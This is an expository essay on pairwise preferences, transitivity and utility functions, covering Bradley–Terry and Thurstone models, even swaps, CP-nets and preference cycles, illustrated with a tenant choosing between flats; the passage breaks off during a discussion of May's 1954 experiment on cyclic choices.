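# Chains of pairwise preferences, cycles, and the utility functions learned from them

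## What does a utility function require of pairwise preferences?

In a pairwise comparison, an agent looks at two options and picks the one it prefers. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists uses of the method on beverages, lotteries, moral values and typewriter ribbons, among other things. Researchers use it because people find it easier to compare two objects than to rank a long list. An agent can also chain comparisons when a direct one is too hard. If it cannot weigh x against z, it may still be able to weigh x against y and y against z, and then use those two answers to choose between x and z.

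That last step assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then it prefers x to z. Sometimes preferences form a cycle instead. Utility functions rely on the same assumption. A utility function gives each option one number, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use such functions to describe consumers, decision theorists use them to define rational choice, and machine learning engineers fit them to people's judgments to train language models. Whether a utility function exists depends on the pairwise preferences.

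### Preferences as arrows

An agent strictly prefers x to y, written $x \succ y$, when it finds x better. It is indifferent, $x \sim y$, when it finds the two equal in value. It weakly prefers x to y, $x \succeq y$, when either holds, meaning that it finds x at least as good as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are subjective, in that they belong to some agent, and comparative, so "x is good" does not express a preference.

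Two conditions on $\succeq$ do nearly all the work:

- **Completeness:** for any x and y, either $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$ (or both).
- **Transitivity:** if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$.

Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks, because an agent may have no judgment about two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent between them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the Giza pyramids or the giant panda species lost. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *Preferences and Utility*, gives one defence of the condition, which is that an agent has to act, and by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to the other.

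Preferences that are complete in this sense may not be transitive. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an agent by two relations. The first contains only the comparisons that the agent finds easy, and it is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. The second contains whatever the agent picks when it has to choose from every pair, so it is complete, but the hard choices in it can form cycles.

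We can draw an agent's preferences as a dot for each option and an arrow from x to y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y. If the preferences are complete and transitive, we can arrange the dots in a line, with ties side by side, so that every arrow points the same way. A preference cycle is a closed loop of arrows, in which the agent prefers each option to the next and the last to the first.

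If the agent has compared every pair, any cycle of more than three options includes three options that violate transitivity. Suppose $a \succ b \succ c \succ d \succ a$. If $a \succ c$, then a, c and d form a cycle. If $c \succ a$, then a, b and c do. If $a \sim c$, then b is worse than a but better than c, which also violates transitivity. The same argument applies to longer cycles, so checking every triple is enough to rule out cycles of any length.

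### Counting as a utility function

A utility function U represents an agent's preferences when $U(x) \ge U(y)$ holds exactly if $x \succeq y$ does. For a finite set of options such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. One direction is immediate, since the relation "greater than or equal to" between numbers is itself complete and transitive. For the other direction, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* suggests simply counting:

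$$U(x) = \#\{y : x \succeq y\}$$

The utility $U(x)$ is the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. This makes $U(x) \ge U(y)$ exactly when $x \succeq y$. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option counted for y, so $U(x) \ge U(y)$. If $x \succeq y$ fails, completeness gives $y \succ x$, so every option counted for x is also counted for y. Option y is counted for itself but not for x, so $U(y) > U(x)$. For four flats with $A \succ B \sim C \succ D$, the utilities are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

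With a cycle, no choice of numbers will do. Preferences $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$ would need

$$U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x),$$

and no number is greater than itself. Softening two of the three arrows into indifference doesn't help either, since $U(x) = U(y) = U(z) > U(x)$ is just as impossible.

An agent has often compared only some of the pairs, and then the theorem doesn't apply directly. For this case, Nishimura and Ok cite the economist Kotaro Suzumura's result that a partial set of preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive one exactly when no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one. The same condition keeps chains from contradicting each other. If it holds, and one chain leads from x down to z and includes a strict preference, then no other chain leads from z back to x.

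Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when the set of options is infinite. A further condition is needed, usually continuity. For example, lexicographic preferences over two continuous quantities, which rank options by the first quantity and use the second only to break ties, are complete, transitive and free of cycles, but no utility function represents them.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

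The flats could also have had the utilities 100, 7, 7 and −2. Any strictly increasing transformation of U represents the same preferences. Economists call such a function *ordinal* because only the order of the numbers has meaning. In the counts, the step from D to C is twice as large as the step from B to A, but that ratio is meaningless.

Economists once thought the sizes of utilities were meaningful because they took utility to be an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure this amount and that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of summarising it.

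A *cardinal* utility function is one whose differences can be compared with each other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got one in 1944 without going back to pleasure, by letting the agent compare lotteries as well as outcomes. In the textbook's version of their axioms, completeness and transitivity stay, now over lotteries too, and four more conditions join them:

- **Monotonicity:** the agent prefers a larger chance of the better of two outcomes.
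- **Decomposability:** only the final outcomes and their probabilities matter, so a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery it amounts to.
- **Continuity:** if $x \succ y \succ z$, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between y and a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise.
- **Substitutability:** replacing an outcome in a lottery by one that is at least as good never makes the lottery worse.

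We can then define the utility of any outcome o as the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the textbook's example, a cautious agent needs more than a 73% chance of a million dollars before giving up a certain half million. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the million), half a million has utility 0.73 for this agent, so the first half million adds 0.73 and the second only 0.27. To value a complicated lottery, we replace each outcome in it with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery and use decomposability to collapse the result into a single lottery. Its utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, i.e. expected utility.

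Only the zero and unit of the scale can still be chosen freely, as with temperature. On the received view, meaningful utility differences can be derived from choices under risk, choices over time or some other structure in which parts of an option contribute separately, and otherwise must be assumed directly. The philosopher Jean Baccelli describes this view as an allegation that seems to have gone unchallenged.

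Preferences over lotteries must meet all the earlier requirements, including the transitivity axiom, and some additional ones. The textbook defends transitivity with the money pump argument, that an agent with cyclic preferences would pay repeatedly to go around the cycle.

### When the same question gets different answers

People don't always choose the same way twice, so a single observed choice of z over x might be a slip. The usual remedy is to work with choice probabilities. Write $p_{xy}$ for how often an agent chooses x over y when it faces the same comparison repeatedly, so that $p_{yx} = 1 - p_{xy}$. (Economists also use the symbol for the share of a population that prefers x, which is a different thing with the same algebra.)

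Transitivity now comes in grades. Suppose that $p_{xy}$ and $p_{yz}$ are both at least 1/2.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** $p_{xz}$ is at least 1/2.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** $p_{xz}$ is at least the smaller of $p_{xy}$ and $p_{yz}$.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** $p_{xz}$ is at least the larger of the two.

If $p_{xy} = 0.6$ and $p_{yz} = 0.8$, for instance, the three thresholds for $p_{xz}$ are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

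Weak stochastic transitivity applies the earlier condition to choice probabilities. We say that x is at least as good as y whenever $p_{xy} \ge 1/2$. This relation is complete because $p_{xy}$ and $p_{yx}$ cannot both be below one half, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that weak stochastic transitivity is exactly the statement that it is transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) describes the result as a ranking with possible ties, so the counting proof applies unchanged. Weak stochastic transitivity is therefore the condition we need if we only want the option with the higher utility to win at least half the time.

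Strong stochastic transitivity fails in ordinary cases. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle, x, was slightly larger than two others, y and z, which had equal areas. Rectangle y resembled x in shape, while z did not. The inmates picked x over y 85% of the time, split evenly between y and z, and picked x over z only 67% of the time. These choices satisfy the weak and moderate forms of stochastic transitivity, because 67% is more than half, but the strong form would require the inmates to pick x over z at least 85% of the time.

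The statistician Leonard Savage had a version with preferences. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, the child would choose it over the plain one every time, but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time too. In both examples, the easy comparison is easy because the two options are so alike, and comparing either of them with a different kind of option can still be hard.

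Weak stochastic transitivity is a loose requirement. An agent can satisfy it while choosing x over y and y over z 95% of the time each, but x over z only 51% of the time. He and Natenzon measure this looseness by counting how many orderings of the choice probabilities, from largest to smallest, each condition permits. With three options, moderate stochastic transitivity permits two thirds of the orderings that the weak form permits. With four options it permits less than a quarter, and with five less than one in seventeen.

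### From scores to probabilities

To predict *how often* x beats y, and not just which of them wins more, one needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. Cattelan's review sets the two classical rules side by side. Both give each option a score s and make the choice probability depend on the difference of scores through a symmetric S-shaped curve. With the logistic curve one gets the Bradley–Terry model:

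$$p_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}} = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

With the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$ one gets the simplest form of Thurstone's model:

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(s_x - s_y)$$

Cattelan illustrates Thurstone's model with 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. London scored 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model gives a probability of $\Phi(0.421)$, or 66%, that a student prefers London to Paris. In the data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference; with the undecided split evenly, London's share is 65.7%. The zero of the scale is arbitrary (Cattelan puts it at Stockholm). A student who dislikes all six universities could make the same choices as one who likes them all, so pairwise data can't distinguish the two.

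The Bradley–Terry model has a property that makes it especially convenient for chains. Solve its formula for the difference of scores and the result is the log odds of the choice:

$$\ln \frac{p_{xy}}{1 - p_{xy}} = s_x - s_y$$

Since $(s_x - s_y) + (s_y - s_z) = s_x - s_z$, log odds add along a chain. Suppose an agent chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. Each link has odds of 7 to 3, or log odds of about 0.847. These add to about 1.695, or odds of 49 to 9, so the agent should choose x over z with probability 49/58, or 84.5%. With a third link at 70%, the agent should choose the first option over the last 92.7% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity follows because the sum of two log odds that are zero or more is at least as large as either of them.

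Around a closed loop the log odds must cancel. Duncan Luce stated the condition in 1959 as a product rule:

$$p_{xy}\,p_{yz}\,p_{zx} = p_{xz}\,p_{zy}\,p_{yx}$$

He and Natenzon interpret the rule to mean that a cycle of choices in one direction is exactly as likely as a cycle in the other. Luce showed that, as long as no choice probability is zero, the rule holds for every triple if and only if Bradley–Terry scores exist. The rule is much stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. The inmates' choices between rectangles satisfy the weaker condition, but they chose x over z 67% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model would predict 85% from the links at 85% and 50%.

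The difference between two options' Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably an agent picks one over the other, which can differ from how much the agent would risk to get it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure the latter. For example, nearly everyone takes ten dollars over five nearly every time, so the log odds are very large, and so is the difference between the scores, even though only five dollars is at stake.

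Thurstone's original model had more room for cases like the rectangles. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from 1927, he supposed that each option produces a momentary impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions have means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ (Thurstone called them discriminal dispersions) and correlation r, then

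$$p_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_x\sigma_y}}\right)$$

The denominator is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. It is small for two bicycles, because whatever makes one more appealing on a given day also makes the other more appealing. It is large for a bicycle and a pony, which moves the probability closer to one half. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which specimen C is better than B by only two thirds as much as B is better than A, but observers would notice both differences 71% of the time because the spreads are unequal.

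The option x beats y at least half the time exactly when $\mu_x \ge \mu_y$, whatever the spreads. The means therefore serve as a utility function, and weak stochastic transitivity always holds. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail, for example when x, y and z have uncorrelated impressions with means 3, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 1, 1 and 7. Then x beats y 92% of the time and y beats z 56% of the time, but x beats z only 66% of the time. For this reason, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) can include only the simple form of Thurstone's model, where every pair has the same spread, among the models that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

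The moderate form still holds, by a short proof that He and Natenzon credit to a 1976 paper by Henry Halff. The spread for x and z is at most the spread for x and y plus the spread for y and z. So the ratio of gap to spread for the ends of the chain is at least the sum of the two gaps divided by the sum of the two spreads. That quotient is a weighted average of the ratios for the two links, so it cannot be less than the smaller ratio. The general model therefore guarantees only that the preference between the ends is at least as strong as the weaker of the two links. If both links are at 70%, the ends are at 70% or higher, and guaranteeing 84.5% requires Bradley–Terry's stricter assumption.

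## How can a comparison of complex options be broken into a chain of simpler ones?

Suppose a tenant has to choose between two flats.

| | Monthly rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal flat | $1,400 | 45 minutes | 70 m² |
| Station flat | $1,600 | 20 minutes | 55 m² |

The canal flat is cheaper and larger, but the station flat is closer to work. At least four procedures replace the tenant's choice between them with a series of smaller questions. The procedures differ in the questions she answers and in the assumptions needed to combine her answers.

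### What makes a pair easy to compare

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose two principles. For a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when they are more alike. They are easiest to compare when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect.

Their example is a phone customer who uses 12 GB a month. Plan x costs $11 a month plus $3.35 per GB, plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60 per GB, and plan y costs $10.50 plus $4.45 per GB. The customer would pay $51.20 for either of the first two and $63.90 for y. The customer can easily see that x is better than y because the two monthly fees are nearly the same, but needs some arithmetic to see that x′ is better than y.

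Shubatt and Yang measure the ease of a comparison by a ratio:

$$\frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k(x_k-y_k)|}$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of attribute k in option x, $\beta_k$ is the value of one unit of it, and $U(x)$ is the sum of the $\beta_k x_k$. The denominator adds the advantages on both sides, and the numerator is the difference between the two totals. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates and close to 0 when large advantages nearly cancel. It is 0.93 for x and y, and 0.23 for x′ and y.

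Suppose the tenant values a minute of commuting at $10 of monthly rent and a square metre at $8. The canal flat's advantages then come to $320 and the station flat's to $250, so the ratio is 70/570, or about 0.12, which makes this a hard comparison.

The researchers tested the measure on 662 choices between goods with several attributes. They had told participants how much each attribute was worth, so every question had a correct answer. Participants chose the worse option about 5% of the time when the ratio was highest and more than 30% of the time when it was lowest. The ratio also predicted errors in choices between lotteries and between delayed payments. That evidence is a little weaker, because an error there means a choice that departs from the best-fitting model of the participants' tastes.

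### Sorting and calibrating

The most thorough procedure follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of utility. The tenant first sorts every possible outcome from worst to best, then uses lotteries to place each one on a scale between the two extremes.

With ten possible rents, ten commutes and ten sizes, there are 1,000 possible flats, which can be ranked in 1000! ways. In the worst case, each pairwise comparison rules out at most half of the remaining rankings. Since $\log_2(1000!)$ is about 8,529.4, any sorting method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in that case. Binary insertion compares each new flat with the middle one of those already sorted, then with the middle one of the remaining half, and so on. It never needs more than 8,977 comparisons, which would take about 25 hours at ten seconds each.

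There are 499,500 pairs of flats, so the tenant answers fewer than 2% of the possible questions. The method infers the other answers by assuming that her preferences are transitive. Under that assumption, if she prefers a new flat to the middle one, she also prefers it to every flat ranked below the middle one.

The second step uses the best-or-worst lotteries that define cardinal utility. If she takes the lottery over the station flat, we lower the chance p of the best flat, and if she takes the station flat, we raise it. Seven questions narrow p down to within one percentage point. Suppose she turns out to be indifferent when the chance of the worst flat is 45% and the chance of the best is 55%. The station flat then has utility 0.55, the chance of the *best* outcome. If the canal flat comes out at 0.60, the comparison is a chain of three links:

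$$\text{canal} \sim \text{60\% lottery} \succ \text{55\% lottery} \sim \text{station}$$

The monotonicity axiom supplies the middle link, and transitivity joins the three.

The calibration requires only the worst and best outcomes, which a tenant who always wants lower rent, a shorter commute and more space already knows without sorting. Fourteen lottery questions are enough for two flats. Sorting is still a useful check, since the calibrated utilities should rank the outcomes in the same order.

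Lottery questions aren't easy, though, because a flat and a gamble over two other flats have little in common. Shubatt and Yang argue that this kind of difficulty can bias valuations as well as make them noisy. In their model, some lotteries are easier to compare with money than others, which distorts the amounts people name. The model predicts that the distortion reverses when people name a probability instead of an amount.

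Decision analysts usually save work by treating attributes separately. In the traditional interview, as McGeachie (2007) describes it in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, the analyst identifies the relevant attributes, checks which are independent, uses gambles to find a utility function for each independent group, and finds the groups' relative weights. If rent, commute and size are all independent, the tenant calibrates only the eight intermediate levels of each, for a total of 24 levels instead of 998 flats. McGeachie still considers the process lengthy, and unnecessary for many applications. Another shortcut is to fit a neural network directly to the available comparisons.

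### Even swaps

The decision analysts John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa designed a method that deals only with the options on offer. Their article *Even swaps* says that trade-offs are difficult because each objective has its own basis of comparison, such as a percentage, a rating of high or low, or a colour. *Making Decisions*, a set of course slides on the method, lists three steps: draw up a table of consequences, eliminate dominated options, and make even swaps. In an even swap, the decision maker changes one attribute of an option and adjusts another to compensate, so that the new option is exactly as good as the old one.

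The table of flats has no dominated option, so the tenant begins to swap:

1. She imagines that the canal flat's commute falls from 45 to 20 minutes, and decides that a rent increase of $250 would exactly offset this. The canal flat is therefore as good as an imaginary flat with a rent of $1,650, a 20-minute commute and 70 m². Both commutes are now 20 minutes, so she crosses out that column.
2. She imagines that the station flat grows from 55 to 70 m², and decides that this is worth $120. The station flat is as good as one with a rent of $1,720, a 20-minute commute and 70 m². She crosses out size too.
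3. Only rent is left, and $1,650 is better than $1,720. She takes the canal flat.

Comparing two options with m attributes takes at most m − 1 swaps. Each swap removes a difference in one attribute and moves its value to another, which makes the remaining comparison easier by Shubatt and Yang's measure. They call this the simplification property. In the tenant's case, the ratio rises from 0.12 to 0.41 after the first swap and to 1 after the second. But she has had to set two prices, each of which should make two flats exactly equal, and the ratio for equal flats is zero, so the difficulty has moved into setting the prices. If she has undervalued her time and overvalued space by more than $70 in total, the station flat is the better one.

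Transitivity allows her to put the original flats back in place of the imaginary ones. Crossing out a column requires a further assumption. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define a set of attributes as *preferentially independent* of the rest when the preference between two combinations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of its values is the same whatever values the other attributes take, as long as both options share them:

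$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are any two combinations of values of the other attributes. In the example, the tenant's ranking of combinations of rent and size must not depend on the commute, but it might. She may want a large flat to enjoy in the evenings if her commute is short, and a small one that needs less cleaning if it is long. She would then get the price wrong if she crossed out the commute and priced the extra space with her present long commute in mind. She doesn't need the assumption if she keeps in mind that both flats are now 20 minutes from work.

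A bolder step turns the two prices into general rates. The tenant paid $250 for 25 minutes and $120 for 15 m², i.e. $10 per minute and $8 per square metre. If these rates hold everywhere, then

$$U = -\text{rent} - 10 \times \text{commute} + 8 \times \text{size}$$

ranks all 1,000 flats on the basis of two answers. McGeachie generalises this idea by interpreting trade-off statements as constraints on the slopes of a utility function. "Colour is five times as important as price", for example, means that utility rises five times as fast in the direction of better colours as in the direction of better prices. The rates needn't be constant, but the more widely we apply one, the more we are assuming about comparisons that nobody has made.

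The order and direction of the swaps shouldn't matter if the swaps are truly even. But in an experiment reported in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016), different sequences of swaps systematically led to different choices. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion and scale compatibility, two biases that build up over successive swaps. Loss aversion makes people demand more in return for losing something than they would give up to get it. Scale compatibility makes them put extra weight on the attribute in which they state their answer.

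Loss aversion can reverse the tenant's choice of flat. Suppose she would pay $250 to cut 25 minutes from her commute but wants $330 off the rent to accept 25 minutes more. This time she makes both swaps on the station flat. Enlarging it to 70 m² raises its rent to $1,720, and lengthening its commute to 45 minutes lowers the rent to $1,390. The canal flat, with the same commute and size, costs $1,400, so she now takes the station flat. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suggest procedures for cancelling out such biases. A simple one would be to ask her for both amounts and use their average, here $290, which favours the canal flat by $30.

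### Other things equal

Many everyday preferences concern one attribute at a time. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were choosing furniture that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

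A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, collects statements of this kind. For each attribute, the agent names the other attributes that affect her preference over its values, which are called its parents. She then ranks the values for every combination of the parents' values, other things being equal. Consider a second tenant, who prefers:

- low rent to high rent;
- a short commute to a long one;
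- a large flat to a small one if the commute is short, and a small flat to a large one if it is long.

The commute is the parent of size. An *improving flip* changes a single attribute to a value that the tenant ranks higher, given the values of its parents. Take two flats with the same low rent, a large one far from work and a small one close to it. None of her statements compares them, but two flips connect them:

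$$(\text{low, long, large}) \rightarrow (\text{low, long, small}) \rightarrow (\text{low, short, small})$$

The first flip applies her preference about size when the commute is long, and the second applies her preference for a short commute. By transitivity, she prefers the small flat close to work.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that whenever such a sequence exists, every ranking that agrees with the agent's statements puts the last option above the first. If no such sequence exists, and no attribute depends on itself through a cycle of parents, some ranking that agrees with the statements puts the first option above the last. Checking whether one option dominates another therefore means searching for such a sequence, and *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) notes that the search can start from either end.

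The second tenant's statements imply more than she may have realised. When two flats have the same rent, they give a complete ranking:

$$(\text{short, large}) \succ (\text{short, small}) \succ (\text{long, small}) \succ (\text{long, large})$$

A short commute now takes priority over the right size, although she never said which was more important. The priority comes from the phrase "other things equal". She prefers a short commute for flats of any size, so she prefers a small flat with a short commute to a small flat with a long one, even though small is the right size only when the commute is long. Boutilier and colleagues find the same unstated priority in a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and wants the wine to match.

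The procedure can't settle the original choice. The canal flat is large and has low rent but a long commute, while the station flat is small and has high rent but a short commute. Moving from the canal flat to the station flat would raise the rent, and moving the other way would lengthen the commute. No improving flip does either, so no sequence of improving flips leads from one flat to the other. Other-things-equal statements don't commit the agent to a particular trade-off between attributes. McGeachie shows how to add numerical trade-offs to a CP-net, which would let the second tenant state how much rent a shorter commute is worth.

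Even when a chain exists, it may be hard to find. For attributes with two values each, the difficulty depends on the pattern of parents:

| Pattern of dependencies | Difficulty of checking dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree (each attribute has at most one parent, with no circles) | Time quadratic in the number of attributes |
| No loops even if we ignore the direction of dependence | Polynomial time |
| No circles, and at most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
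| Any pattern, including circles | PSPACE-complete |

The first three results are in Boutilier and colleagues' paper, which assumes a fixed limit on the number of parents per attribute. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove the last in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014). No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems in less than exponential time, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. The search never has to undo a flip in a tree, but in other networks an early flip can lead to a dead end. If there is no limit on the number of parents, the shortest sequence of flips can be exponentially long.

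It is often enough to answer an easier question than whether one option is better than another. To find the best option in a network without cycles, the agent sets each attribute to its preferred value, starting with those that have no parents. A shop can also find, in polynomial time, an order for its products that is compatible with a customer's statements, because it doesn't have to prove that each product is better than the next.

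A network without circles is always consistent, meaning that at least one ranking agrees with all its statements, but a network with circles may not be. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and white wine with fish and fish with white wine. Each choice depends on the other, but the preferences over whole meals contain no cycle. If a tenant instead wants the curtains to match the walls and the walls to contrast with the curtains, her preferences form a cycle. Starting with both white, she would rather have grey walls, then grey curtains, then white walls, and then white curtains again. In general, deciding whether a network contains such a cycle is also PSPACE-complete.

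How much this matters in practice is disputed. Boutilier and colleagues had trouble thinking of natural networks with circles, since a circle implies that its attributes are equally important, and they suggest merging such attributes into one. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that networks without circles can't express even the preferences of the diner. (Merging food and wine into a single attribute called "meal" would work for the diner, but with many attributes it brings back the long list of combinations that CP-nets were meant to avoid.)

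Indifference can cause a cycle even without a circle of parents. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between living north and south of the river, other things equal, but wants a bicycle shed in the north and a parking space in the south. Then

$$(\text{north, shed}) \succ (\text{north, parking}) \sim (\text{south, parking}) \succ (\text{south, shed}) \sim (\text{north, shed}).$$

Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and conclude that nobody with such conditional preferences can be indifferent between the two sides, other things being equal. The tenant probably meant only that the two good combinations are equally good.

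### Joining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, starts from smaller fragments that he calls *partial preferences*. A partial preference ranks only the options that a person compares within a single mental model, and it has a weight for its strength. The task is to combine many of these preferences into one utility function.

His first method gave each partial preference its own small utility function, normalised to a standard size, and added these functions together. If x is preferred to y with weight 1, x gains half a point and y loses half a point. Let A be the canal flat, B the station flat, and C, D and E three other flats. Suppose the first tenant has made five comparisons of equal weight: $A \succ B$, $A \succ C$, $B \succ C$, $B \succ D$ and $B \succ E$.

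| Flat | Sum of normalised utilities | Least-squares utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (canal) | 1 | 0.67 |
| B (station) | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

A and B have the same sum, even though the tenant preferred A in the only direct comparison between them. B draws level because she preferred it to D and E, which she never compared with A. If she also preferred B to a sixth flat, B would move ahead. A sum of this kind partly measures how often an option happened to be compared.

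Armstrong's replacement chooses utilities so that the difference between each pair is as close as possible to the weight of the comparison. With all weights equal to 1, it minimises

$$\sum_{x \succ y}\bigl(U(x)-U(y)-1\bigr)^2$$

over all the comparisons made. If we fix B at 0, this gives the last column of the table, where A is above B. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 that the chain through B implies and the 1 that the direct comparison implies. D ends up 5/3 below A without any direct comparison. Transitivity alone would show only that A is better than D. The number depends on the stronger assumption that strengths of preference add along a chain, as log odds do in the Bradley–Terry model.

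No chain connects flats that belong to separate groups of comparisons. Suppose the tenant has ranked four flats in one city and three in another, but has never compared flats across cities. Armstrong's method gives each group the same average utility because there is no reason to do otherwise. If she compared only neighbours in each ranking, the best flat in the first city scores 1.5 and the best in the second scores 1. This is arbitrary, since every flat in the second city might be better than every flat in the first. The scores also depend on how finely we divide the options. If we add two near-copies of the second city's worst flat, each ranked just below the last with weight 1, the score of that city's best flat rises to 2 and overtakes the first city's. Even if the copies' weights are close to zero, it rises to 1.4. A single comparison between the cities would remove the need to assume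 equal averages.

### Errors along a chain

Longer chains give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If each link is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten links in a chain are correct with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. To get all ten correct 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each one correct 99.5% of the time. Binary insertion needs about ten comparisons to place a flat among 1,000, so at 95% accuracy roughly four flats in ten would end up in the wrong place. A mistake in the first comparison puts a flat in the wrong half of the list.

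The consequences of an error depend on the procedure. In a fixed chain of strict preferences, one reversed answer usually breaks the chain, and the agent notices that she has no conclusion. If she misprices an even swap, she gets no such warning. If each price has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $30, the total error has a standard deviation of about $42 after two swaps and $95 after ten. Biases in the same direction grow faster because they add up in full, so a bias of $10 per swap comes to $100 after ten.

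There is also a limit to how much a chain can simplify a choice. Shubatt and Yang's model belongs to the class that He and Natenzon studied, for which moderate stochastic transitivity holds, so the direct comparison is at least as reliable as the weaker of two links. If the agent gets the direct comparison right only 65% of the time, no option y of intermediate value can raise both links above 65%. The chance of getting both links right is therefore no higher than the chance of getting the direct comparison right.

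On this model, then, a chain has to help in other ways. It can help an agent who has no answer to the direct question, or reduce the number of questions when there are many options. It can also use links that are more reliable than an ordinary choice, such as a firm rule about one attribute or a price that the tenant has checked against other flats. People may also handle comparisons with many attributes worse than the model predicts, and splitting them up would then help more.

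A second path between the same two options can reveal errors in the first. The tenant's first pair of swaps put the canal flat ahead by $70, while the second pair put the station flat ahead by $10. The $80 difference equals the gap between her two prices for 25 minutes of commuting. If the paths had agreed, she would have had more reason to trust the result, but not proof, because both measure value in rent and could share a bias. A direct comparison can also serve as the second path. Philosophers have described chains in which each small step looks like an improvement but the last option seems clearly worse than the first.

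When two paths give different results, the difference doesn't show which link is wrong. The tenant can repeat each comparison several times to average out random errors. If the results still differ, either the way the questions are asked biases her answers, as it did with the commute, or her preferences form a cycle.

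## Why do sensible pairwise comparisons form cycles?

A person can compare options sensibly one pair at a time and still end up with a cycle. This happens when her way of comparing breaks an assumption that chaining depends on, and different ways of comparing break different assumptions.

### Winning on most criteria

A tenant scores three flats from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria, with 3 as the best score.

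| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She thinks the criteria are equally important, so she prefers whichever flat is better on most of them. Flat y beats x on commute and size, z beats y on rent and size, and x beats z on rent and commute. Her preferences form a cycle:

$$x \succ z \succ y \succ x$$

Her rule ignores how much a flat wins by. Flat y is better than x by one point on two criteria and worse by two points on the third, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. If she added up the scores, each flat would get 6 and she would be indifferent between them.

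Chaining fails here because z's win over y and y's win over x rest on partly different criteria. Size is the only criterion on which z beats y and y beats x. x is better than z on the other two.

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for such cycles among 62 college students. He described three hypothetical marriage partners, ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. The students compared two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Each partner they chose was better than the alternative on two of the three criteria, and May concluded that these students had followed the majority of criteria.

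The 27% would be weak evidence on its own. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles, so a quarter of the students would have produced a cycle by flipping coins. But coin flips would produce cycles in both directions equally often, and all 17 students went in the direction that the majority rule predicts. Occasional slips don't explain the result well either. If students with transitive rankings make independent slips at the same rate in every comparison, at most 4 in 27 of them will produce this particular cycle, or about nine of the 62.

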